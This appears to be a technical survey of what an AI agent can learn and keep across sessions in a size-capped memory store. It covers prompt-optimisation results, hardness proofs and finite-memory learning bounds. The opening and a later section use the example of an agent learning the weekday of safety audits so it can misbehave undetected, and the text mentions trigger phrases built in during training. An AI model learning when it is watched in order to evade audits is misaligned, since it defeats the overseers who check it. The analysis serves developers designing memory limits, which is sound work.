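The argument also requires a way to score notes, and a wrong guess may have consequences. For example, if an agent stores the weekday on which safety audits happen, a fresh copy without the note has only seven possibilities to try, but it can test them only by misbehaving on each day and waiting to see whether anyone notices. Guessing a password is similar if the system locks after a few wrong attempts. In such cases, even a three-bit note can be more useful than seven trials.

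When a developer replays a note to look for dangerous behaviour, a ten-minute trial covers only some of the inputs the agent might later receive. The note can therefore score well and still cause harm on an input the trial left out.

Even where the argument holds, an agent without the note would have to repeat the search in every session, so a 20-bit note can replace ten billion trials over 10,000 sessions.

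### Searches that outlast a session

The software enforces the bit limit at the end of every session, so the limit applies to an unfinished search as well as to the result. Some searches need little space. To go through about a million (2^20) candidates, an agent only needs to store its current position, the best candidate so far and that candidate's score. The first two take 20 bits each. At 1,000 candidates per session, the agent would finish after about 1,050 sessions with a store of well under 100 bits.

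Factoring a large number takes far more space than storing the result. Root.cz reports that the main step in factoring RSA-260 produced 13.85 billion numerical relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct. The next step combined them in a matrix with 656 million rows and 98.4 billion non-zero entries. The result, one prime factor, takes only about 430 bits.

An agent with a 1,000-bit store could carry that factor from one session to the next, but not the relations needed to find it. It would have to finish the computation in one session or save the data outside the store. It could instead try one divisor after another and remember only its position, but for RSA-896 there are more than 10^134 numbers below the smaller factor. A cap on the store therefore restricts long searches much more if the developer also limits the computation in each session and removes other places to save data.

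### How hard it is to find a good prompt

An agent can only write a good note if it can find one. Yu and colleagues prove that finding good prompts is hard in general. Their result concerns NP, the class of yes/no problems whose yes answers a computer can quickly verify from a proposed solution. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

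In their version of the problem, the input is a transformer, a list of questions with the desired answers, a maximum loss and a limit on the prompt's length. The limit grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the answers. Deciding whether any prompt within the limit keeps the loss within the maximum is NP-complete, even for a single question with a single answer. The same is true if the model always picks the most probable next token and must give the exact answer. Finding the prompt with the lowest loss is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

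The proof starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether a set of variables can be assigned "true" or "false" so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Yu and colleagues show how to turn any such list into a vocabulary, a transformer and a task for which a good prompt exists exactly when all the conditions can hold at once. A fast method for finding good prompts would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

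Whether a fast method exists is the P versus NP question, and most computer scientists believe that none does. A research version of Claude proved in November 2026 that VP and VNP, two related algebraic classes, differ, but P versus NP was still open in early December, as Eisele notes.

The theorem shows that, unless P equals NP, no method is fast for all transformers and tasks, but we can infer little from it about any particular agent. The transformers in the proof encode logic puzzles, whereas an agent's model was trained on text and may respond to prompts in much more regular ways. A nearly optimal prompt can also be easy to find even when the best one is hard to find.

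The theorem concerns how the work grows as the problem gets larger, so it sets no minimum for one model with a store of fixed size. A 20-bit store has about a million possible notes whether or not the general problem is NP-hard. Hardness in the worst case also differs from hardness in a typical case. Nobody has proved that factoring is NP-hard, and many experts doubt that it is, yet factoring RSA-896 took 30 GPU-years. A developer relying on good notes being hard to find would need evidence about typical notes for the actual model, which this theorem does not provide.

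The difficulty of finding a good prompt also would not stop someone who already has one. Another person might write the prompt into a document that the agent reads, or the people who trained the model might have built in a response to a particular phrase.

Hardness can also work against the developer. One prompt that triggers a harmful behaviour proves that the behaviour is possible, and anyone can check it by running the model. To show that no such prompt exists, a developer may have to rule out every possible prompt, and nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that none exists.

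## What optimised notes have achieved in practice

A prompt is often easy to improve, even though finding the best one is hard in general, and a language model can do most of the searching. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced OPRO, an early method whose best prompts beat human-written ones by up to 8% on GSM8K.

Most later methods use a similar loop. Software gives the frozen model a candidate note, runs the model on practice tasks and scores the results. A language model, often the same one, then reads the note and a record of the attempts and writes a revised note. The software keeps whichever note scores best and repeats the process.

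### Four ways to write a note

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a one-line instruction and tests each revision on three practice tasks. If a revision beats its predecessor, the program adds it to a pool of candidates and scores it on a larger validation set. The program then randomly picks the next note to revise from those with the best score on at least one validation task. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the program always revised the best note so far. The model that writes the revisions also receives explanations, such as a list of the documents a search missed, so one trial can provide much more information than the single bit in a pass/fail result.

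*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) takes a simpler approach. An agent rewrites its whole memory as it works through a series of problems, without needing the correct answers. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a list of separate entries, called a playbook. One model call draws lessons from an attempt, another turns them into new entries, and ordinary software adds these to the list without changing the existing ones.

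In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a model went through 100 competition problems three times, attempting each problem five times per pass, for a total of 1,500 attempts. It compared its successes with its failures and wrote short lessons about the differences.

### Gains per bit and per trial

The table compares one result for each method, with tokens converted to bits at 16.6 bits per token, as for the Hermes files. AppWorld is a set of simulated everyday apps, such as email and music, that agents use to carry out errands.

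| Source and model | Task | Score before and after | Trial runs | Tokens in note | Bits | Points per 10,000 bits | Points per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Mini | HotpotQA | 38.0 → 69.0 | about 6,900 | about 2,000 | 33,000 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| Cai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 74.0 → 78.0 | 1,500 | about 2,000 | 33,000 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
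| Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld, average of four scores | 42.4 → 59.4 | 357 | about 14,000 | 230,000 | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld, normal tasks | 63.7 → 66.7 | 60 | 18,282 | 303,000 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

Several of these figures are estimates. The first length comes from the four instructions that Agrawal and colleagues print for HotpotQA, which total about 9,500 characters. The number of runs is their figure for Qwen3-8B on the same task. Cai and colleagues ended up with 48 lessons and asked for at most 32 words in each, though some are longer. The length for Zhang and colleagues is the extra input the model received per call in a shorter run. A cost breakdown in their paper lists 2,075 runs for one pass through the practice tasks, so the gain per run could be almost six times smaller.

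Points gained on different tasks are also not equivalent, but Zhang and colleagues compared their method with GEPA directly on AppWorld. GEPA gained 4.0 points after 1,434 runs, while their method gained 17.0 after 357. GEPA's note was so short that the model received slightly less input per call than with the original prompt. The longer note was worth the space on this task, although Zhang and colleagues were evaluating their own method.

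All these notes are far larger than Morris and colleagues' 208-bit weight update, but training that update took about 90,000 attempts. The notes could also be compressed. At the 1.2 bits per character that Kuratov and colleagues achieved with arithmetic coding, the HotpotQA instructions would fit into about 11,000 bits, less than half the raw size of the Hermes files. The agent would need software to decompress them at the start of each session.

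### What is in an optimised note

HotpotQA asks questions that require information from more than one Wikipedia article. The system searches once with the original question, summarises what it finds, writes a second search query, summarises again and then answers. At first, the instruction for the second query only names the inputs and the output. The optimised version for GPT-4.1 Mini is about 550 words long and would just about fill both Hermes files. These extracts come from that instruction and, in the last row, from the one for the final answer:

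| Kind of content | Extract |
|---|---|
| A habit the model already has | "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question or restating known facts" |
| A fact about the task | "First-hop documents often cover one entity or aspect in the question" |
| A procedure | "Identify the entities or topics mentioned" in the summary, then mention them in the query |
| Answer format | "respond with the nickname alone, not a full sentence" |

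Most of the note describes habits and procedures that GPT-4.1 Mini can already carry out. Nearly every section repeats the instruction to look for missing documents. Only a few sentences give facts that the model could not have guessed, such as what the first search usually misses. One worked example, about the population of Madeira in 2011, illustrates the useful idea of searching for the wider region when the summary covers only one parish, but the particular islands and year are of little use for other questions.

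Procedures seem to help most when they are specific. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompts. These prompts did better than GEPA's on difficult reasoning tasks, which the paper attributes to their giving step-by-step procedures instead of abstract advice. With one such prompt, Google's smaller Flash model scored 91% on a bracket-matching task, while the larger Pro model scored 72.5% without it.

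### What happens when notes get shorter

Zhang and colleagues observed what they call context collapse when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. At step 60, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, or about 2,000 bits, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory at all.

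A useful note may still fit in 2,000 bits despite the collapse. The model wrote a single poor summary of 122 tokens without searching for the best one, and the software adopted it without testing it. A loop that tests each revision first, as GEPA does, would probably have rejected it. But rewriting the whole note is hard to avoid once a capped store is full. When Zhang and colleagues made their own method rewrite the whole playbook each time, its gain on AppWorld's normal tasks dropped from 17.0 points to 3.6.

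They also varied the size limit, using FiNER, a task that assigns terms in financial reports to one of 139 categories. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% without a playbook. With playbooks limited to 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, it scored 78.6%, 78.4% and 78.3%. Cutting the limit tenfold did not lower the score, but even the smallest limit allows nearly eight times as many tokens as the Hermes files hold. The experiment does not show how small the limit can get before performance starts to fall.

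*Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) likewise found little difference between memory budgets of 2,000 and 32,000 tokens. Its agents retrieve only a limited part of their memory for each task, so most of a larger store never reaches the model.

Longer notes often bring little benefit after the first few improvements. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) tracked prompt length during the search. On HotpotQA and a financial calculation task, scores rose early and then stayed roughly level while the prompts kept growing. On a set of maths problems, scores rose overall, but some later, longer prompts did worse than earlier ones. In the programming experiments of *HERO* (2026), Zhang and colleagues' method produced playbooks of 17,000 to 53,000 tokens, while HERO's prompts improved results with only 1,400 to 2,500 tokens.

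Shortening notes is riskier when the agent doesn't know what it will have to do next. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) compared full records of experiences with versions compressed by a model that did not know the later task. The full records improved results more. The compressed versions often left out the text containing the answer, which may explain the difference, though the experiment doesn't prove it. The full records still did better when the researchers padded the other inputs to the same length, so their advantage did not come from length alone.

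*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) used GEPA to improve the instructions for a component that asks questions on an agent's behalf. The optimised instructions scored higher than the originals, but the originals did just as well when padded with meaningless text to the same length. The added length therefore explained the gain, and any measurement of gain per bit should include a comparison with a note padded with filler to the same length.

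### Luck, answer format and stored search

Some reported gains are just luck. If a program tests many notes on a few tasks and keeps the best, it tends to pick one whose score happened to come out too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this with Qwen3.5-4B on two tasks, sorting questions by type and sorting bank customers' requests. The search started from an instruction that already worked well:

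| Practice items per test | Task | Reported gain | Gain on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Question types | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| 16 | Bank requests | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| 256 | Question types | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| 256 | Bank requests | 3.3 | 1.8 |

With only 16 items, none of the reported improvement was real. When the search started from a single sentence instead, the model gained 37 to 39 points on new items in the first task and 13 to 15 in the second. The first rewrite accounted for about 90% or more of the final gain, so searching longer added little.

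Other studies found a smaller gap. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the examples used to select them and 5.2 on new ones. Of the 12 that had improved on the first set, three did worse on the second. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) selected prompts on 24 research tasks and tested the best one on 500 tasks about other topics, where the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. This gain was smaller than during selection but clearly more than chance would explain.

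The scores that Agrawal and colleagues report also come from separate test questions, so luck in selecting notes cannot explain most of their gain on HotpotQA, but answer format might. Their system for HoVer, a fact-checking task, is almost the same as the one for HotpotQA, but its score depends on which documents it finds, not on how the answer is worded. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA gained 31.0 points on HotpotQA and only 5.3 on HoVer. Three other optimisers gained at least 20 points on HotpotQA and less than 2.5 on HoVer. This suggests that much of the HotpotQA gain came from learning to give answers in the expected form. The explanation fits Qwen3-8B much less well, because GEPA gained 20.0 points on HotpotQA and 17.0 on HoVer with that model.

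Format alone can have large effects. Agrawal and colleagues also searched for an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems without contradicting the task, and found one that mixed the request with trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The model's mathematical ability presumably had not changed; it failed mostly because it ended its responses with the literal words "final answer" where the number should have been.

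Cai and colleagues tested whether the trials mattered by asking DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus to write the same number of lessons without attempting any problems. With those lessons, its average on the two AIME tests was slightly lower than with none. Lessons from the trials added 4.0 points, which is only a little more than one extra problem on each 30-problem test. The note therefore preserved something from the 1,500 attempts, since the model could not have written equally good advice straight away. But when the researchers withheld the correct answers during the search, the gain was less than one point, so most of the benefit depended on information from outside the model and not just on the computation.

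Results on FiNER show the same dependence on outside information. Zhang and colleagues' playbook raised the score by 7.6 points when the model saw the correct labels during practice and by 0.4 when it didn't. On AppWorld, the gain was 17.0 points with the correct answers and 14.8 without them. There the agent can see whether its code runs, so the environment supplies feedback.

*Sleep-time Compute* (2025) provides stronger evidence that a note can preserve the results of computation. In its experiments, a model works on background material before it knows the question, then uses the results to answer it. With the same number of tokens used after the question arrived, this worked better than making several separate attempts, even though those attempts counted as a success if any one of them was right. At some token budgets, however, letting the model think for longer after it saw the question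 worked slightly better.

A long search can also improve results on a fixed set of tasks. Agrawal and colleagues used a GPT-4o agent to write programs for a specialised AMD chip. With up to ten rounds of corrections, the programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity on average. A single optimised prompt raised this to 26.85%, compared with 16.33% when the agent looked things up in technical manuals as it worked. The search also drew on such manuals, so the prompt could include facts from them as well as lessons from trial and error. The search used the same tasks as the final measurement, so the result is weak evidence of how well the prompt would work for other programs.

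### Notes for other models

A note optimised with one model often helps another. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts for Qwen3-8B and gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini, which gained an average of 9.0 points over six tasks, compared with 12.2 from prompts optimised for it directly. HotpotQA accounts for about half of the transferred gain, so some of that gain may again come from answer format. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) also found that prompts from Qwen3-8B mostly remained useful for Gemma-4 and gpt-oss-20b.

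Larger comparisons of prompt transfer are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved prompts for chess puzzles between models in 49 combinations. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. Notes that explain a task probably transfer better than notes that correct one model's mistakes.

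Agent playbooks can also cause problems in a new setting. In *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) found clear benefits in a simulated household, but on a customer-service test only one of 135 individual effects remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In one web-search experiment, the agent repeated queries and stopped too late, which greatly increased its costs.

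Very short notes may depend more on the model that reads them. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened worked examples as far as each model allowed. When the procedure shortened them further, to 68 and 93 tokens in two cases, they became less useful to other models. The sampling settings also changed, so length may not be the only cause. Even so, a densely written store may not work after a developer replaces the frozen model.

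### Whether gains shrink as models improve

Up to a point, better models benefit more, because writing useful lessons requires a model to diagnose its own mistakes. With Zhang and colleagues' method, Llama-3.3-70B gained only 2.4 points on FiNER, while GPT-5.1 gained 7.5. Cai and colleagues' lessons made QwQ-32B slightly worse at web searches, though the difference was one question out of 51.

Beyond that point, general advice may have little left to improve. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) tried four families of prompt optimisers on strong reasoning models and found no gains on five outside benchmarks. In three of five runs without a safeguard, the search produced a degraded prompt. This fits the rule that a behaviour takes fewer bits to select as the model becomes more likely to produce it unprompted. A model that already checks its work gains nothing from a note telling it to do so, but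 it still needs a note that gives the port a particular server uses.

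## What a capped store can learn from experience

A server's port number takes 16 bits to store, and an agent can learn it in a single session. Other lessons require evidence from many sessions, and the store has to hold that evidence until the agent has enough to reach a conclusion. A limit can therefore keep an agent from learning something that would easily fit in the store, if the evidence for it takes up too much space.

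### A machine with 2^k states

An agent with a k-bit store is in one of 2^k states between sessions, so it is a finite-state machine. Its state after each session depends on its previous state and on what it observed during the session.

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, calculated how well such a machine can tell two hypotheses apart when it has unlimited data. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, both possibilities are equally likely at first, and the agent sees one toss per session. With unlimited memory, it could count heads and become as certain as it liked. With S states and a fixed rule for moving between them, its long-run error rate is at least

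1/(γ^((S−1)/2) + 1).

Here γ measures how informative a single observation can be. Heads is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, and tails is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67 times as likely. Dividing the larger ratio by the smaller gives γ = 2.25. The last column of the table is for a coin that lands heads either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time:

| Store | States | Lowest error, 60% or 40% heads | Lowest error, 50.1% or 49.9% heads |
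|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 40% | 49.9% |
| 2 bits | 4 | 22.9% | 49.7% |
| 3 bits | 8 | 5.5% | 49.3% |
| 5 bits | 32 | about 1 in 290,000 | 46.9% |
| 8 bits | 256 | about 10^−45 | 26.5% |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about 10^−180 | 1.6% |

The error never reaches zero because an unlucky series of tosses can always take the machine from one end of its range to the other, and unlimited data contain an unlimited number of such series. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, outline the proof. In the long run, the machine spends a certain share of its time in each state. For each state, divide the share under one hypothesis by the share under the other, and put the states in order of this ratio. The ratio can grow by a factor of at most γ from one state to the next, so from the first state to the last it grows by at most γ^(S−1). For eight states and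 the 60/40 coin, this is a factor of about 292. If α and β are the error rates under the two hypotheses, it follows that

αβ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − β)/γ^(S−1).

Setting α equal to β gives Hellman and Cover's formula. They also describe machines that come arbitrarily close to the limit. For the coin, such a machine moves up one state after heads and down one after tails, but it leaves the two end states only rarely, depending on an additional random draw.

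Berg and colleagues report that, for any number of states, there are problems on which every machine without randomness is wrong almost half the time, while a randomised one is almost always right. Randomness cannot make a store hold more facts, but it can help an agent learn, and agents that pick their tokens at random already have a source of it.

For most stores, the floor is too low to matter. Shamir observes in *Fundamental Limits of Online and Distributed Algorithms for Statistical Learning and Estimation* that such limits usually become relevant only when the amount of data is exponential in the size of the memory. Larger sessions also help. An agent that sees 100 tosses of the 60/40 coin in one session can identify the favored side about 97% of the time by choosing the majority result, even with an empty store.

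### The date as a free counter

Hellman and Cover's limit applies only if the rule for updating the store never changes. If the rule can depend on the number of observations so far, two bits are enough to bring the error as close to zero as one likes. Berg and colleagues describe Cover's method for doing this. One bit holds the current guess, and the other records whether the current run of identical coin tosses is unbroken. The agent alternates between looking for a run of heads and a run of tails, and changes its guess only when it finds one.

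The agent looks for runs that slowly get longer. If the i-th attempt requires a run of about log₂ i tosses and the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the chance of success is about i^−0.74 for heads and i^−1.32 for tails. Over all attempts, the chances for heads add up to infinity, while those for tails have a finite sum. The agent will therefore keep finding runs of heads forever but will eventually stop finding runs of tails.

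Counting the attempts would normally take up more and more of the store. But if the software shows the date at the start of each session, the agent doesn't have to store the count. Berg and colleagues also cite a proof that, with such a counter, M + 1 states are enough to tell M hypotheses apart. If safety audits might take place on any one of the seven days of the week, eight states, or exactly three bits, are enough. In principle, an agent could learn the right day from unreliable hints with a store barely larger than it needs to hold the answer.

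*Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) extends Hellman and Cover's result to cases where an adversary chooses the source of the data from a known set. The limit keeps the same form, with γ replaced by a worst-case value, and a machine with one extra state can always match it.

### Using more data in place of memory

A small store can also slow learning without preventing it. Suppose a daily report contains d yes/no indicators. All are fair coin tosses except one, which is "yes" with probability ½ + ρ. Naming that indicator takes only 20 bits when d is one million.

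An agent that can keep a running average for each of the d indicators needs a number of reports proportional to (log d)/ρ². Shamir proves that an agent with b bits of memory, which sees one report at a time, needs a number at least proportional to d/(bρ²). If the number of indicators doubles, the memory-limited agent needs twice as many reports, while the other agent needs only slightly more. The memory-limited agent can come close to Shamir's limit by tracking as many indicators as fit in its store, checking whether one stands out, and then moving on to the next group.

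Shamir also considers agents that see n reports at a time, which is close to the session model used here. The limit is weaker for these agents, and the proof covers only biases of at most 1/(4n), which are too small to detect within a single batch. If one session contains enough reports to reveal the biased indicator, the agent can find it and store the 20-bit answer.

### A 1,000-bit answer that needs 40,000 bits to learn

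For some lessons, more data can't practically make up for too little memory. One example is parity learning. Suppose a panel has 1,000 switches, and an unknown subset of them controls a lamp. The lamp is on whenever an odd number of the controlling switches are on. In each session, somebody sets all the switches at random, and the agent sees their positions and whether the lamp is on. The agent has to work out which switches control the lamp, and the answer takes 1,000 bits, one per switch.

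If there are three switches and only the first and third control the lamp, the setting on-on-off turns it on because one controlling switch is on, and on-on-on turns it off because two are. Averages don't help, because unless a single switch controls the lamp alone, each switch is on half the time whether the lamp is on or off.

Each example is an equation about the answer, in arithmetic that records only whether a number is odd or even. A little over 1,000 random examples normally determine the answer, and Gaussian elimination, a standard method, finds it quickly. But each example has 1,001 bits, so storing them all takes about a million bits. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, notes that efficient bookkeeping reduces this to about n²/4 bits for n switches, or 250,000 bits here. An agent can instead test possible answers one at a time with little more than 1,000 bits, but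 there are 2^1,000 answers to test.

Raz proved that any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n, the number of switches. For 1,000 switches, the threshold is 40,000 bits. Berg and colleagues put the number of examples at 2^(n/25) or more, which is about a trillion for 1,000 switches. Raz's theorem does not specify the rate of growth, so the trillion is only a rough guide.

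The two Hermes memory files, at 28,600 bits, have room for 28 copies of the answer, but an agent that saw one example per session could not learn the answer in any realistic time.

The proof is easiest to follow for a learner whose store records a set of equations it has found to be true. To find the answer, the learner must at some point know 200 independent equations. The examples are very unlikely to lead it to a particular set of 200 chosen in advance. A new example brings the learner closer to that set only if it is a combination of equations from the set and equations the learner already has. There are at most 2^400 such combinations among 2^1,000 possible settings, so the chance is at most 2^−600. The learner needs 200 such examples, and the probability of getting them all is about 2^−120,000. Even a trillion attempts hardly change this figure. To have a good chance of reaching some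 set of 200 equations, the learner therefore needs an enormous number of possible states, and so a large store.

Most of Raz's work went into extending this argument to stores that record anything else. That extension weakens the bound, which is one reason the proven threshold is no higher than 40,000 bits.

### Which lessons are hard to learn this way

Parity is an artificial problem, but similar limits apply to other problems. Berg and colleagues describe a later theorem of Raz's that covers a large class of learning problems. They also describe a result for lamps that sometimes give the wrong reading, in which the memory threshold rises as the readings become less reliable. *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (2026) lists trade-offs between memory and data in linear regression, principal component analysis and prediction from expert advice.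 Even a learner that goes through the same examples twice still needs a number of examples exponential in √n if its memory is well below n^1.5 bits, according to *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023).

Lessons that do show up in averages are much easier to learn. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) gives a theorem about rules that a learner can find from averages over the data, such as how often customers who mention a deadline also ask for a refund. If there are C possible rules and the learner needs m such averages, each accurate to within 1/m, it can learn the rule from a stream of examples with memory proportional to log C × log m. For 2^1,000 possible rules and a million averages, the memory needed is about 20,000 bits times a constant. Many everyday lessons, such as which approach usually works, are probably of this kind.

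Raz also used this difficulty to build an encryption scheme. Two people share a random n-bit key. To send each bit, they draw a random public string, compute its parity with the key as in the lamp problem, and use the result to disguise the bit. An eavesdropper with less than n²/25 bits of memory cannot work out the key, even after seeing a vast number of messages and the bits they disguise.

### How session size changes the limit

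Raz assumes that a learner can revisit an earlier example only if it has stored it, and the memory limit applies at every step. In an agent, the k-bit limit applies only between sessions. If a single session supplies a little over 1,000 examples, the agent can put them in a scratch file, run Gaussian elimination and store the 1,000-bit answer. The examples come to about a million bits, about half of what fits in the context window of Llama 3.2 1B. The theorem then does not rule out learning the answer, even though the store is no larger.

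The agent can still learn all 1,000 switches if each session supplies slightly fewer than 1,000 examples. Suppose each session supplies 980 independent examples. Gaussian elimination can combine them into an equation that involves only 21 chosen switches and takes 22 bits to store. After about two dozen sessions, the agent will normally have enough of these equations to work out the 21 switches, and the stored equations never take up more than 462 bits. It can then find the other 979 switches within another session or two. With only 500 examples per session, however, the same method would have to collect equations about 501 switches, and storing them would take up to about 63,000 bits even with efficient bookkeeping.

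The bit limit alone therefore doesn't determine what an agent can learn. A developer relying on this kind of limit must also restrict how much related evidence one session can contain. A large context window is not enough if each session contains only one example, but it is enough if a user pastes in a year of records.

### Learning many tasks in turn

Large sessions help less when the evidence comes from many different tasks. *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) studies a learner that meets t tasks one after another. The learner can see unlimited examples during each task, but it carries only its memory to the next, and at the end it has to do well on all of them. This is almost exactly the situation of an agent with a capped store and sessions of unlimited length.

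They assume that one rule from a known family fits all the tasks. Let b be the number of bits in a data point, and let d be the family's VC dimension, the largest number of data points that its rules can label in every possible way. Writing down one rule takes at most about d × b bits. For some families, however, a learner that may make errors on a share ε of examples needs memory proportional to

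t × d × b/ε.

With ten times as many tasks, it needs ten times as much memory, although the final rule is no longer than before.

A simplified version of the paper's example shows why. The items fall into t groups. Each of the first t tasks shows d items from a different group, all labelled "yes". The last task shows items from just one of these groups, all labelled "no". The complete rule is short. Every item outside that group is a "yes", and inside it only the d items from the earlier task are. But the learner finds out which group matters only after it has seen all of them, so until then it has to remember the d items from every group. The same problem affects any agent that has to shorten its notes before it knows what it will need them for.

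Seeing the tasks again helps a lot. Chen and colleagues give a method that makes c passes through the whole series and reduces the factor t/ε to (t/ε)^(2/c), apart from smaller factors. For 100 tasks and an error of 1%, t/ε is 10,000. With four passes the factor is 100, and with eight it is 10. On each pass, the method concentrates on examples that its earlier rules got wrong, and its final answer is a vote among these rules. If the answer has to be a single rule from the family, extra passes help much less. An agent whose work repeats every month gets such passes automatically, so a cap restricts it less than it restricts an agent whose tasks never return.

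*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) gives a simpler limit for unrelated tasks. If doing better than chance on each task takes at least R bits, a store of C bits can hold enough for at most C/R tasks. For example, a 1,000-bit store can hold enough for at most 20 unrelated tasks that need 50 bits each.

### Why a good score with a short note is seldom luck

A small store leaves fewer notes to choose from, so a note that scores well in tests is less likely to have done so by chance.

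Take a single note, picked before the tests. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its score on N independent tests exceeds its true success rate by more than g is at most e^(−2Ng²). The chance that this happens to any of the 2^k possible notes is at most 2^k times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability δ gives

g = √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2N)).

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, no note does better in the tests than it really deserves by more than g. The search may be of any kind, and the agent may even have used the same tests to find its note. The table uses 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05:

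| Store | Largest gap after 7,500 tests | Tests needed for a gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 3.4 points | about 3,400 |
| 208 bits | 9.9 points | about 29,000 |
| 1,000 bits | 21.5 points | about 139,000 |
| 28,600 bits | no guarantee | about 4 million |

The second row matches the 13-number update in size and in number of training problems (7,500). If such an update solved 91% of its training problems, it would solve at least 81% of new ones. The last row uses the raw size of the Hermes files, and at that size 7,500 tests give no guarantee about new problems.

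This guarantee depends on the frozen model not having seen the tests during its original training. If the model had memorised the answers to all 7,500 problems, a one-bit note could switch it from reasoning to recall. It would then score 100% on those problems but might fail on every new one. The formula also assumes that future problems resemble the tests, and it covers only average success. A gap of ten points is too wide to be useful for assessing a harmful action that occurs once in a million sessions.

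### Guarantees for real prompts

*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tests how close such guarantees come to actual performance. It uses CLIP, an older model that matches images with text and can classify images given a written description of each category. Most of its experiments search for descriptions one token at a time, keeping whichever token most reduces errors on the training images.

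They calculated two guarantees. The first counts all possible descriptions, as in the formula above. The second replaces k ln 2 with ln(1/P), where P is the probability that a language model, LLaMA-7B, gives to the chosen description. A natural-sounding description then counts as if it were shorter. The table gives error rates in per cent:

| Test | Actual error on new images | Guaranteed limit, by counting | Guaranteed limit, with a language model |
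|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 2.8 | 12.8 | 6.3 |
| ImageNet, with descriptions written by people | 25.6 | 44.8 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-10, with only 20 training images per category | 13.8 | none | 63.4 |

These guarantees were much tighter than earlier ones for neural networks, because those had to cover millions of weights instead of a few words. They are valid only if CLIP had not already seen the training images. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside CLIP's developer could check this, because CLIP's own training data were not public.

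A method can generalise well without a guarantee. Akinwande and colleagues also used 20 images per category to train a simple classifier with many adjustable numbers on CLIP's internal representation of the images. Its error was only 3.8%, far lower than that of the descriptions, but it had no useful guarantee.

Few prompt searches use tens of thousands of examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) used at most 160 comments for Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify as hate speech or not. It too used a language model to score how natural each prompt was, but first gave that model a description of the task. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had the best guarantee and took only about 25 bits by this measure. Its guaranteed error limit was 46.8%, and its actual error was 11.2%. A long prompt chosen only for accuracy took about 120 bits and had no useful guarantee, and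 its actual error was slightly higher, at 14.1%.

Guessing between two answers gives an error of about 50%, so even the best of these guarantees is very weak. It may also be too optimistic, because the formula printed in the paper gives about 61%. Halving the formula's last term reproduces the reported figure.

Yu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap similar to the one above, with larger constants, and show that no general guarantee can do much better when notes are long. For a suitable transformer and set of problems, there is almost always a long enough prompt that succeeds on every test and fails on nearly all other problems. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt of about 370 tokens is enough for 1,000 tests and a gap of 90 points. The transformer in the proof already contains the solutions to every possible selection of tests, and the prompt only identifies the selection.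 Real models are not built this way, but a guarantee for all transformers must also hold for this one. To keep the gap small under such a guarantee, the number of tests therefore has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the note.

### Memorised detail goes first

The ten-point gap for 208 bits is also roughly what an agent could gain by pure memorisation. If the answers to the 7,500 problems were random yes/no labels, the best possible 208-bit note would reproduce about 60% of them instead of 50%, by the same formula as for the 10,000 account labels. It would do no better than chance on new questions. Any improvement in the test score well beyond ten points must therefore carry over, at least in part, to new problems.

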